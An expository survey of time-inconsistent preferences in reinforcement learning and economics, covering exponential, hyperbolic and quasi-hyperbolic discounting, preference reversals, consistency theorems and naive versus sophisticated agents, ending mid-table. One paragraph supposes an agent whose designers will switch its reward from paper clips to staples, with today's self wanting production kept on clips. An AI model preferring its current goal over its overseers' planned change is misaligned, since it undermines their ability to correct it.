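# Time-inconsistent preferences in reinforcement learning: naive and sophisticated agents

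## Discounting, policies and plans that later selves abandon

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when the plan it judges best today is not the one it will judge best later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. For example, a person might decide on Monday to start saving on Friday, but on Friday prefer to start the week after. The usual cause is discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the further off it is. Most ways of discounting change the relative weight of two future dates as those dates get closer, so the agent no longer prefers the plan it based on the old weights.

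In economics, Strotz (1955) asked in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* whether a person who has chosen the best plan for the future will carry it out when free to reconsider. In the literature, a naive agent overlooks its coming change of mind, a sophisticated agent plans around it, and a precommitted agent arranges matters in advance so that it makes no difference. The same question arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act, when the agent does not discount rewards in the standard way or its reward function is going to change.

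### The reinforcement-learning setting

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* distinguishes the agent, which learns and makes decisions, from the environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step, the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a, and the environment responds with a numerical reward r and a new state. In a Markov decision process, the probability of each next state and reward depends only on the current state and action.

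A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines it broadly, as a mapping from every possible history of actions, rewards and observations to an action. A common, simpler kind of policy depends only on the current state.

The agent tries to maximise its return, a weighted sum of the rewards to come. If D(t) is the weight on a reward t steps from now, and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, the return is

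D(0)r₀ + D(1)r₁ + D(2)r₂ + …

Adding up rewards without discounting would be simpler, but the total could be infinite for an agent that might run forever. The agent would also be indifferent between a reward now and the same reward a thousand steps later.

The value of an action, written Q(s,a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. In his lecture notes *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, the economist Laibson (2018) considers someone who counts today's rewards in full and all later rewards at half. Exercise takes 6 units of effort on the day and brings a benefit of 8 afterwards. Exercising today is therefore worth −6 + ½·8 = −2. Skipping today is worth ½(−6 + 8) = 1 if the person exercises tomorrow instead, and 0 if the person never exercises. Skipping today thus has two different values in the same state, depending on the policy that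 follows.

### Three discount functions

A discount function is the list of weights D(0), D(1), D(2) and so on. Three of them recur throughout the literature.

| Discount function | Weight on a reward t steps away | Example | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 30 | t = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^t | γ = 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.215 | 0.204 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | k = 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.0323 | 0.0313 |
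| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 at t = 0, then βγ^t | β = 0.5, γ = 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.490 | 0.370 | 0.366 |

All three give a present reward the weight 1.

Exponential discounting, which some papers call geometric, multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Reinforcement learning usually uses this form. Lattimore and Hutter mention a philosophical justification for it: an agent that has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step, and doesn't care what happens after its death, will discount rewards exponentially. Exponential discounting also matches a fixed interest rate, and its weights have a finite sum.

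Exponential discounting doesn't describe people well, because no single γ fits a person who strongly prefers today to tomorrow and still cares about next year. Laibson illustrates this with two discount rates. At 1 per cent a day, 100 units of benefit a year from now are worth only about 2.6 units today. At 5 per cent a year, the person barely prefers today to tomorrow, since 100 units tomorrow are worth 99.99 today.

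Hyperbolic discounting is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones. With k = 1 per day, the weight halves between today and tomorrow but falls by only about 3 per cent between day 30 and day 31. A smaller k makes the agent more farsighted. Psychologists arrived at functions of this shape through experiments on animals and later applied them to humans. The weights 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … have no finite sum, so an endless stream of equal rewards would have infinite value. Lattimore and Hutter avoid this either by considering only environments in which rewards die away or by raising the denominator to a power slightly greater than one.

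Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a compromise. The weights are 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on, where γ is the per-step discount factor and β, the present-bias factor, normally lies between 0 and 1. The factor β enters once, as a penalty on everything that is not happening now, and beyond the first step the weights shrink at a constant rate. With β = 1 the function is exponential. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, an article of 1997, gave the function its name, and he valued it because it mimics the hyperbolic shape while keeping most of the mathematical convenience of the exponential one. He writes δ where reinforcement learning has γ. Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, keep γ but write σ for β. They carry the function over to action values by replacing the exponential weights in Q(s,a) with the quasi-hyperbolic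 ones:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + expected value of (βγr₁ + βγ²r₂ + βγ³r₃ + …)

Under exponential discounting, there is an optimal policy that uses the same rule at every step and always picks the action with the highest Q-value under that policy. Eshwar and colleagues point out that neither property is guaranteed under quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The policy that is best from now on may prescribe one action on this visit to a state and a different one on the next.

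### A preference reversal

Lattimore and Hutter note that many people say they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but change their minds when the 30 days are up and the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day does the same. From 30 days away, the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. After 30 days, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth only 110/2 = 55.

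| Days until the $100 | Present value of the $100 | Present value of the $110, one day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 9.17 | $110 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | neither |
| 8 | 11.11 | 11.00 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | $100 |

The agent's preference reverses nine days before the smaller payment is due, although the agent has learned nothing new and the sums and dates have not changed. When it first compared the payments, the extra day of waiting was one thirty-first of the delay. The extra day is now a tenth of the delay, and a 10 per cent larger payment no longer outweighs it.

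An exponential discounter never reverses its preference as the rewards get closer. If the $100 is d days away, the agent compares 100γ^d with 110γ^(d+1). Dividing both by γ^d leaves 100 and 110γ, so the choice does not depend on d. With γ = 0.95, the agent compares 100 with 104.5 and waits for the $110 at every distance; from 30 days away, the two values are 21.5 and 22.4. With γ below 10/11, or about 0.909, it prefers the $100 at every distance.

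Quasi-hyperbolic discounting also produces the reversal, but later. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the two payments are worth 37.0 and 40.3 when the $100 is 30 days away. The day before the $100 is due, they are worth 49.5 and 53.9, so the agent still plans to wait. The preference reverses only when the $100 is available immediately, because β no longer applies to it but still halves the $110, making the two values 100 and 54.5.

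Dollar amounts make the arithmetic easy to follow, but choices between them are poor evidence of how people discount. Laibson warns in his lecture that, because anyone who can borrow or save can move money between dates, choices between earlier and later money should in principle reveal the interest rate a person faces, and that in practice they do not seem to measure even that. Choices between things people consume immediately are better evidence, although they have confounds too. He cites an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998) in which overwhelming majorities chose a healthy snack for the following week and an unhealthy one to eat immediately.

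### From Strotz to Laibson

Strotz considered a person with a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period of time. He assumed there was no risk, so any change of plan had to come from the person's preferences. At each moment, the person ranks the possible consumption plans by a weighted sum of the satisfaction they yield at each date, where the weight depends on how far that date is from the present.

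This dependence on distance can lead a person to abandon a plan. Strotz gives the example of the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. Its weight stays the same as the day approaches if the date matters because it is his birthday, but changes, and probably grows, if the date matters because it is a certain number of months away. A discount function that depends only on the delay from now is called a sliding discount function because it moves forward with the agent. As it moves, the relative weights of two future dates may change, and then the division of goods between them that was best yesterday is no longer best. Strotz found that the person keeps to the original plan only if the weights fall at a constant rate, as they do in exponential discounting.

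For everyone else, Strotz described three outcomes. A person who does not notice the inconsistency keeps revising the plan and becomes what Strotz called a spendthrift. A person who does notice may "precommit", either by closing off future options or by attaching a penalty to them. Strotz gave the example of taking his own salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine and earned the interest. A person who notices but cannot precommit can use consistent planning, which means rejecting any plan they would not follow through and choosing the best of the rest.

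He also described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals", the idea on which later work rests. He compared such a person to a family of brothers who live on the proceeds of an estate. Each year the oldest decides how to divide the money, then dies, and the next oldest takes over. Every brother cares about all the others, but each weighs them differently, so the head of the family has to reckon with a successor who will divide the money differently. In current terms, each brother is a self, meaning the agent at one time step, treated as a separate chooser with that step's preferences.

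Robert Pollak introduced the distinction between naive and sophisticated agents in a 1968 article, according to *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight* (Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner, 2021). Neither agent can commit to a plan, but only the sophisticated one is aware that its preferences are inconsistent. Pollak worked out how each would consume a fixed stock of goods over time. When utility is logarithmic in consumption, the two paths are identical, so awareness of the inconsistency does not always change what an agent does.

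In the same year, *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) moved the conflict from one lifetime to a line of generations, each of which decides how much to save for the next. It introduced the weights 1, βγ, βγ², and so on, to measure how much a generation cares about its descendants. Borissov and colleagues note that Phelps and Pollak also recognised the sophisticated path as a Nash equilibrium between the generations, in which no generation gains by changing its choice alone.

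Laibson's 1997 article applied the same weights to a single person. It treats a consumption problem with T periods as a game with T players, each a self that controls spending in only one period. Neighbouring selves conflict because they discount the same rewards differently. When today's self compares a reward tomorrow with one the day after, it discounts the later one by γ. Tomorrow's self discounts that later reward by βγ, because the nearer one is now immediate. Laibson assumed that consumers foresee this conflict, whereas George Akerlof, in a 1991 paper that used a special case of the same weights, had assumed that they do not.

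A naive agent plans as if its later selves will share its present preferences, and makes a new plan at every step. A sophisticated agent predicts what its later selves will do and chooses its best action given that prediction. A precommitted agent fixes the plan that is best by its first self's preferences and keeps to it. Marín-Solano and Navas (2009), in *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors*, also use the precommitted plan to describe the naive agent, because it is the plan a naive agent makes at the start. The naive agent carries out the first step of this plan and then replaces the rest.

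In the exercise example, the naive agent skips today because it expects to exercise tomorrow, which gives skipping a value of 1. Tomorrow it reasons the same way. The sophisticated agent sees that tomorrow's self will also skip, so it gives skipping a value of 0. That is still better than the −2 from exercising today, so it also skips. According to Laibson's lecture, one visible difference is that only the naive agent joins a gym. An agent that could make a binding commitment today to exercise tomorrow would get the value of 1 that the naive agent only expects.

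A change in the reward function can also make an agent's present and later selves disagree. Suppose an agent is rewarded for making paper clips, and its designers will switch the reward to staples tomorrow. Today's self would like the factory to keep making clips, and tomorrow's self will want to convert it, even if both discount exponentially with the same γ. Strotz confined his main results to a discount function that slides forward in time, and remarked that consistent planning becomes more involved if preferences change over time in any other way, as they do here.

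## Which discount functions keep an agent to its plan

Lattimore and Hutter drop Strotz's assumption that a reward's discount depends only on how far in the future it is. They let the discount function change in any way as the agent gets older, and give an exact condition for the agent's preferences to be time-consistent.

### The discount matrix

At time j, the agent gives a reward that arrives at time t the weight d_t^j. Here t is a date, not a delay, so a reward on day 10 has t = 10 for every j. Lattimore and Hutter call the list of weights used at time j a discount vector. The vectors for all j, side by side, form the discount matrix. At time j, the agent ranks policies by the expected sum of d_t^j · r_t over all dates t from j onwards.

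A sliding discount function is the special case in which the weight depends only on the delay t − j. The matrix also covers agents whose patience changes with age. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, a later version of the paper, Lattimore and Hutter argue that age-dependent functions best model many agents, particularly humans.

The table below shows the first entries of the matrix for two versions of hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per day. The sliding version counts delays from the present, and the anchored version always counts them from day 1.

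| Day of the reward | Sliding, day-1 self | Sliding, day-2 self | Sliding, day-3 self | Anchored, day-1 self | Anchored, day-2 self | Anchored, day-3 self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

### The condition for time consistency

Lattimore and Hutter call a discount matrix time-consistent if, in every environment, all the selves agree on the best action in each situation still ahead of them. An agent with an inconsistent matrix may still keep to its plan in an environment where it never meets a choice on which its selves disagree.

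Their theorem is that a matrix is time-consistent exactly when each later self's weights are the first self's weights multiplied by a constant:

d_t^j = α_j · d_t^1 for every date t from j onwards

The constant α_j can differ from one self to another, but it must be the same for all dates.

One half of the proof is that multiplying all of a self's weights by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the best policy stays the best.

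For the other half, Lattimore and Hutter offer the agent a choice between two rewards on different days. In the sliding half of the table, the day-1 self weights day 2 by 1/2 and day 3 by 1/3, so it is indifferent between a reward of 2 on day 2 and a reward of 3 on day 3. The day-2 self weights the same days by 1 and 1/2, so it values the rewards at 2 and 1.5 and prefers the earlier one. If the later reward rises to 3.5, the day-1 self prefers to wait (1.17 against 1), but the day-2 self still prefers the earlier reward (2 against 1.75).

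The same construction works whenever two selves disagree about the ratio between the weights of two dates, so time consistency requires every self to have the same ratio for every pair of dates. Each self's weights must therefore equal a common set of weights multiplied by a single constant for that self. The constant that fits days 2 and 3 must also fit days 3 and 4, because both pairs include day 3, and the same reasoning applies to each later pair.

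Strotz's result follows in two lines. If the discount function slides, the day-2 self gives date t + 1 the weight that the day-1 self gives date t, so d_{t+1}^2 = d_t^1. If the function is also time-consistent, d_{t+1}^2 = α₂ · d_{t+1}^1. Together these give

d_{t+1}^1 = d_t^1 / α₂

Each weight is the previous one multiplied by the same number, γ = 1/α₂, which gives the exponential weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. An agent that does not discount (γ = 1) also keeps to its plan.

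An agent can abandon its plan even if each of its selves discounts exponentially, because their discount factors may differ. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents whose discount factor changes over time in this way. Suppose the agent has γ = 0.95 today and γ = 0.8 tomorrow, and can have $100 tomorrow or $110 the day after. Valued as of tomorrow, the $110 is worth $104.50 to today's self, who plans to wait, but only $88 to tomorrow's self, who takes the $100. The paper treats this conflict as a game between the selves.

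### Lifetimes, horizons and anchored weights

An agent with a fixed lifetime gives weight 1 to every reward before some date m and 0 to every reward after it. All its selves have the same weights, so it is time-consistent. Its drawback, according to Lattimore and Hutter, is that someone has to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

An agent with a constant horizon gives weight 1 to the next H steps, counting the current one, and 0 to all later steps. With H = 2, the day-1 self gives day 3 a weight of 0, but the day-2 self gives it a weight of 1. Multiplying by a constant can't turn 0 into 1, so this agent is time-inconsistent, and in the worst case it puts off collecting a reward forever. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have this kind of horizon. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious problems seem rare in practice, presumably because few strategic games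 arrange rewards in a way that would cause them.

Anchored hyperbolic weights are time-consistent because every self uses the same list. On day 1, the agent values $100 on day 31 and $110 on day 32 as the sliding agent does, so it plans to wait. On day 31, it still has the same values, so it waits. Any list of weights is time-consistent if each weight stays fixed to its calendar date. Lattimore and Hutter note that every time-consistent matrix has this form, up to rescaling.

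The anchored agent becomes more patient with age. If it can have $100 immediately or $110 a day later, it takes the $100 on day 1, because day 2 counts for half as much as day 1. On day 31 it waits for the $110, because day 32 counts for 31/32 as much as day 31. The two offers concern different dates, so the agent hasn't changed its mind.

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting on a simulated agent that had an accurate model of its environment. They reproduced several known theoretical results in a simple Markov decision process.

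### An unknown risk of death

Anchored weights arise naturally when an agent discounts because of risk. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen, though crows may eat them first. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the crows arrive, given that they have not yet arrived. If λ is constant and the bird knows it, the berries survive until time t with probability e^(−λt), so the bird should discount exponentially.

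Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered a hazard rate that is constant but unknown. The agent then has to average e^(−λt) over the rates it considers possible. Suppose its prior, meaning its belief before it has any evidence, is an exponential distribution with mean k. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), which restates the result for reinforcement learning, gives this prior as (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average over all λ from zero upwards is

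∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

The hyperbolic discount function flattens out at long delays because a reward that survives for a long time probably faces a low risk of being lost. An agent that is certain of the rate of this risk discounts exponentially, and other priors over the rate lead to other discount functions.

Whether this agent keeps to its plan depends on whether it learns from surviving, since survival is evidence that the risk is low. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the Bayesian update for gamma distributions, a family that includes the exponential one. With the exponential prior, the expected hazard rate falls from k to k/(1 + ks) after the agent has survived for a time s. The weight on a reward a further u steps away is then

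1/(1 + ku/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks) · 1/(1 + k(s + u))

The last factor is the weight the agent gave to that date at the start. The factor 1 + ks is the same for all future dates, so the new weights are a rescaling of the old ones, and the agent is time-consistent. With k = 1 per day, an agent that has survived 30 days expects a hazard rate of 1/31 per day. It values $110 tomorrow at 106.6 and $100 today at 100, so it waits as planned.

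An agent that ignores the evidence and restarts 1/(1 + kt) from t = 0 every day is the sliding discounter again, so it takes the $100. Prelec (2004) describes the person in Strotz's result as one who "resets the zero on the discount function" when the next decision arrives. This resetting, not the hyperbolic shape alone, causes the reversal.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* attributes changes of preference to a hazard rate that varies over time. This is correct if the agent later chooses between two rewards at the same delays as before. But if the rewards' dates stay fixed, a hazard rate that varies with the date and is the same for both rewards cannot change which one the agent prefers.

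Dasgupta and Maskin therefore reject Sozou's model as an explanation of preference reversals. In their example, a person can do a seven-hour tax return on April 1 or an eight-hour one on April 15. In February the person chooses April 1, but when that day comes, they want to postpone. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite, that the person becomes more determined not to postpone. By the formula above, the gap between the two values does grow, but their ratio doesn't change, so the person is exactly as willing as before to trade one date for the other.

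They trace the confusion to two meanings of "hyperbolic discounting". Sozou compared a decision about the near future with one about the distant future and found more patience in the distant one. Strotz considered a single decision that a person makes at one time and reconsiders later.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain preference reversals by the possibility that a reward arrives early. Suppose a reward of 100 is due on day 10 and one of 135 on day 20, each with a 3 per cent chance per day of coming early, and that the hazard rate is 5 per cent per day. At the start, the larger reward is worth about 71 and the smaller about 66. If neither has arrived just before day 10, the smaller reward is worth about 100 and the larger only about 92, because the larger reward's chance of coming early has fallen from 60 to 43 per cent. The agent is right to switch, because it has learned that the larger reward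 did not arrive in the first ten days, so a preference reversal does not prove that an agent's preferences are time-inconsistent.

### Stationarity and time invariance

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse when discussing choices between dated payments:

- Stationarity means that one self's ranking of two payments stays the same if both move equally far into the future.
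- Time invariance means that different selves rank two payments alike if the delays, counted from each self's own present, are the same.
- Time consistency means that different selves rank two payments alike if the calendar dates are the same.

Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, suppose that on day 1 an agent with stationary and time-invariant preferences prefers $110 on day 32 to $100 on day 31. By time invariance, the day-31 self also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. By stationarity, it then prefers $110 tomorrow to $100 today. These are the original payments on their original dates, so the agent keeps to its plan.

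According to Halevy, most of the literature assumes time invariance without stating it. Under that assumption, anyone who violates stationarity is time-inconsistent. Without it, a person can violate stationarity and still be time-consistent, like the agent that learns from surviving. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. He gives the example of someone who cares about having wine on day 10 in particular, and still does later.

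Halevy tested the three properties on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students first chose between $100 immediately and a slightly different sum a week later, then between $100 in four weeks and a sum a week after that. Four weeks later, they chose again between $100 immediately and a sum a week later. For each list of choices, Halevy recorded the sum at which a student switched to the later payment. The table below groups the 117 students in the main analysis by which of these sums were equal, and gives a kind of discounting that matches each pattern.

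| Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent | Discounting with this pattern | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | exponential, constant γ | 41 |
| no | yes | no | sliding hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic | 12 |
| no | no | yes | anchored hyperbolic | 15 |
| yes | no | no | exponential, γ changes with age | 25 |
| no | no | no | sliding hyperbolic, k changes with age | 24 |

About 48 per cent of the students were time-consistent, as were 42 per cent of the 59 other students in a second experiment. Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 25 had stationary preferences, so a single-day experiment would have missed their inconsistency. Only 3 of the 12 students in the second row were more impatient about immediate payments, as quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β below 1 requires.

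These counts are strict because they treat a student whose switching point moved by one dollar as having changed. When Halevy allowed a difference of one dollar, the time-consistent share rose to almost 60 per cent. He also suggests that some students changed because they were short of cash. Of the 25 who took every immediate payment on at least one list, only 4 were time-invariant. That fits Laibson's warning about inferring how people discount from choices about money.

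### The cost of small inconsistencies

A computer stores discount weights with rounding errors, so even an exponential discounter may fail the exact condition. Lattimore and Hutter put a limit on the harm. They define regret as the loss, by the first self's weights, when each later self does what it then thinks best instead of following the first self's plan. The distance D(i,j) between two selves is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, over all dates from the later self's time onwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

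regret ≤ ε + D(1,T) + D(1,2) + D(2,3) + … + D(T−1,T)

Here ε is any small positive number, and T is the first date from which the first self expects its plan to yield rewards worth no more than ε.

Suppose γ = 0.99, so the best possible return is 100, and rounding puts neighbouring selves one millionth apart. For ε = 0.01, T is at most about 918 and the distances add up to less than 0.002, so the first self loses at most about 0.012.

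The bound is useful only if all the selves' weights are on a common scale. An exponential discounter can anchor its weights to day 1, so that a reward on day t has weight γ^(t−1) at every step, or it can rescale them at each step so that a reward on the current day has weight 1. It makes the same choices either way, but the distances between its selves are zero only with the anchored weights.

The theorem also covers an agent that discounts exponentially but looks only H steps ahead. This agent is time-inconsistent because at each step it begins to count rewards from one more future date. With γ = 0.99, the bound on its regret is about 46 for H = 100, which offers little reassurance, but less than 0.01 for H = 1,000. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that ignoring rewards beyond a horizon does little harm if the horizon is far enough away.

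Small differences can still add up over many steps. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which each self ignores the immediate reward and gives the same small weight to every later reward up to a final date. Each self puts off a stream of good rewards by one step to get slightly better ones. The resulting regret comes close to the limit, so no general bound could be much tighter.

### Three uses of "time-consistent"

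Lattimore and Hutter, like Halevy, treat time consistency as a property of preferences. Other authors apply the term to policies, in two incompatible ways.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, call a policy time-consistent if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at every later decision. They always judge the policy by the discount weights that apply at time 0, so their agent follows the plan of a precommitted agent. Hyperbolic weights penalise a step of delay less at later dates, so the agent's policy must depend on the time as well as the state. They criticise *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* for using a policy that does not depend on the time, and report that their own method performed better, including on Atari video games.

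In *Portfolio Time Consistency and Utility Weighted Discount Rates*, Mbodji and Pirvu (2024) study an investor with a non-constant discount rate who divides wealth between consumption, a savings account and a stock. They contrast the precommitted strategy with a time-consistent one, which takes into account that the investor's decisions will change. The time-consistent strategy is an equilibrium policy, meaning that none of the investor's successive selves gains by deviating from it if the others follow it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such policy exists in their own setting.

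A sliding hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 has time-inconsistent preferences, but if it chooses between $100 on day 31 and $110 on day 32, either choice can be called time-consistent, depending on the definition. Waiting for the $110 is time-consistent in Moghimi and colleagues' sense, because it is best by the day-1 weights. Taking the $100 is time-consistent in Mbodji and Pirvu's sense, because the day-31 self makes the choice and would not wait.

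Lattimore and Hutter show that if preferences are time-consistent, the optimal plan, the naive agent's behaviour and any equilibrium policy have the same value for every self. Policies can coincide even when preferences are inconsistent. Mbodji and Pirvu note that the equilibrium and precommitted investment strategies are the same if the stock's average growth and volatility are constant.

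## Naive agents, which expect their later selves to agree with them

Because a naive agent carries out only the first step of each plan it makes, its behaviour may match none of the plans.

### The naive policy

Lattimore and Hutter formalise this behaviour as the "mixed policy". Let π_j be the policy that is best according to the weights of the self at time j. The agent takes the action π_1 gives at time 1, then the action π_2 gives in the situation it has reached at time 2, and so on.

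To find π_j, the agent works backwards from the last step. Let W_t^j(s) be the largest weighted sum of rewards that the self at time j expects to be able to collect from time t onwards, starting in state s. Then

W_t^j(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ d_t^j · r(s,a) + expected value of W_{t+1}^j(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. The date t advances through the calculation, but the superscript j does not change, so the agent assumes that every later self will choose by today's weights. It takes the action that gives the maximum at t = j, and repeats the calculation at the next step with the weights d^{j+1}.

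Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting the calculation is simpler. All later rewards carry the same factor β, so β has no effect on how today's self ranks plans for tomorrow onwards. The naive agent therefore expects to behave like an exponential discounter from the next step, and it chooses the action with the highest value of

r(s,a) + βγ · expected value of V*(s′)

where V*(s′) is the best exponentially discounted return from s′. Ordinary planning software can compute V*, and β enters only in the choice of the current action.

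### A reward put off for ever

Lattimore and Hutter use an example to show how badly a naive agent can do. The agent may stop at any step and collect a single reward, which is t/(t + 1) at step t. The reward therefore rises from 1/2 towards 1 but never reaches it. One agent has a constant horizon of two steps, so it counts only the current step and the next. Another discounts exponentially, here with γ = 0.95.

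| Step | Stop now | Stop at the next step, two-step horizon | Stop at the next step, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.814 |

The agent with the two-step horizon always prefers to stop at the next step, because the next reward is slightly larger and counts just as much, so it never stops and never collects a reward. The exponential discounter stops at step 4, as it planned at step 1. In general, it stops at the first step t where 1/(t + 1)² is at most 1 − γ.

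The agent delays endlessly only because it gives full weight to a reward one step away. If it gave every delayed reward a weight of at most 0.9, it would stop by step 9, when the reward is 0.9 and no later reward could be worth more to it. Present bias therefore prevents this kind of delay. A present-biased agent instead puts things off when the cost is immediate and the benefit comes later.

### How much naivety can cost

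In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) studied naive agents that have to finish a task. They represent the task as a graph whose points are stages of progress and whose links are actions with costs. The graph has no loops, so the agent cannot return to an earlier stage. At each point, the agent chooses the route to the goal with the lowest total cost, after multiplying every cost beyond the next one by β, with γ = 1. It takes the first step of that route, then chooses again.

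In one of their examples, β is 0.5 and the agent has three routes.

| Route | Costs of the three steps | True total | Total as the agent sees it at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The agent sets out on route B, which shares its first step with route C. After that step, the agent evaluates the remaining penalty as 8 + 4 = 12 on B and 2 + 8 = 10 on C, so it switches to C. Its total penalty is 26, the highest of the three routes.

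Procrastination is a repeated version of this switch. In a 1991 paper, Akerlof described having to send a parcel and deciding every day to send it the next day. In Kleinberg and Oren's graph version, sending the parcel carries a penalty of c and each day of waiting carries a penalty of x. The agent compares c for sending it now with x + βc for waiting a day, so it waits whenever x is less than (1 − β)c. With c = 10, x = 1 and β = 0.5, the agent compares 10 with 6 every day and keeps waiting until the deadline. Akerlof's parcel left after a few months, when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

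The parcel's total cost grows by a fixed amount per day. Kleinberg and Oren make the loss far larger by letting the cost of finishing grow by a constant factor μ at each step, where μ is less than 1/β, while waiting costs nothing. After j postponements, finishing now costs μ^j. Finishing at the next step costs μ^(j+1), which the agent counts as βμ · μ^j. This is less than μ^j because βμ is less than 1, so the agent waits. With β = 0.5 and μ = 1.5, finishing costs 1 at the start, but the agent counts the cost of finishing one step later as 0.75. After ten postponements, finishing costs 57.7.

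The remaining cost can never grow by more than a factor of 1/β per step. Suppose the lowest-cost way to finish from the agent's current position costs d. The agent evaluates this route as costing at most d, so it moves to a position from which finishing costs d′ only if βd′ ≤ d.

Kleinberg and Oren prove that losses can grow exponentially with the size of the graph only if there are many such steps. Any graph that produces these losses must contain a large "fan", a chain of points that each have their own way to the goal, as in the parcel example, though some neighbouring points may have to be merged for the fan to appear. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) shows that if the graph contains no fan with k points in its chain, the agent's cost is at most (1/β)^(k−2) times the lowest possible cost, and that this limit is exact. For β = 0.5 and k = 5, the limit is 8 times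 the lowest possible cost.

A naive agent may also abandon a task partway through. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = 0.5 on a three-week course that requires two projects. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Completing the course is worth 16, which she counts as 8. At the start, her best plan is to do one project in week 2 and one in week 3. In week 2 she prefers to leave both for week 3, because the perceived cost is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, compared with 4 + 2 = 6 for keeping to the plan. In week 3 doing both projects costs 9, which is more than the perceived reward of 8, so she drops out.

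If the instructor requires one project by the end of week 2, the student completes the course. She would not have asked for this deadline, because her first plan already met it.

The possible loss is much smaller when the agent collects rewards along the way and has no costs. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) shows that a naive agent then always gets at least β times the best possible total. A step may reduce the total that the agent can still collect, but the agent only takes such a step if the immediate reward is at least β times the reduction. Adding up these rewards over all the steps gives the result. It applies to tasks with a last step and quasi-hyperbolic weights with γ = 1, so it does not cover the agent with the two-step horizon.

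### Partial naivety

So far the agent has been unaware of its bias. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) introduced partially naive agents, which know that their later selves will be present-biased but underestimate by how much. Such an agent has a present-bias factor β but believes that its later selves will have a factor β̂ between β and 1. If β̂ = β the agent is sophisticated, and if β̂ = 1 it is fully naive. A partially naive agent predicts that its later selves will act like sophisticated agents with the factor β̂, and then chooses its own action using β. It is certain that β̂ is correct and expects its later selves to believe the same.

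O'Donoghue and Rabin consider a task that has an immediate cost and brings a benefit in every later period. Suppose the cost is 10 and the benefit is 4 a day, with β = 0.5 and γ close enough to 1 to ignore over a few days. By today's weights, putting the task off saves (1 − β) · 10 = 5 and loses β · 4 = 2 per day of delay. The agent therefore tolerates a delay of two days but not three.

Whether the agent ever does the task depends on how much delay it expects its later selves to tolerate. If it expects them to tolerate one day, it believes skipping today will delay the task by at most two days.

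| Believed factor β̂ | Delay it expects later selves to tolerate | Longest delay it expects if it skips today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 2 days | 3 days | does the task by day 3 |
| 0.55 | 2 days | 3 days | does the task by day 3 |
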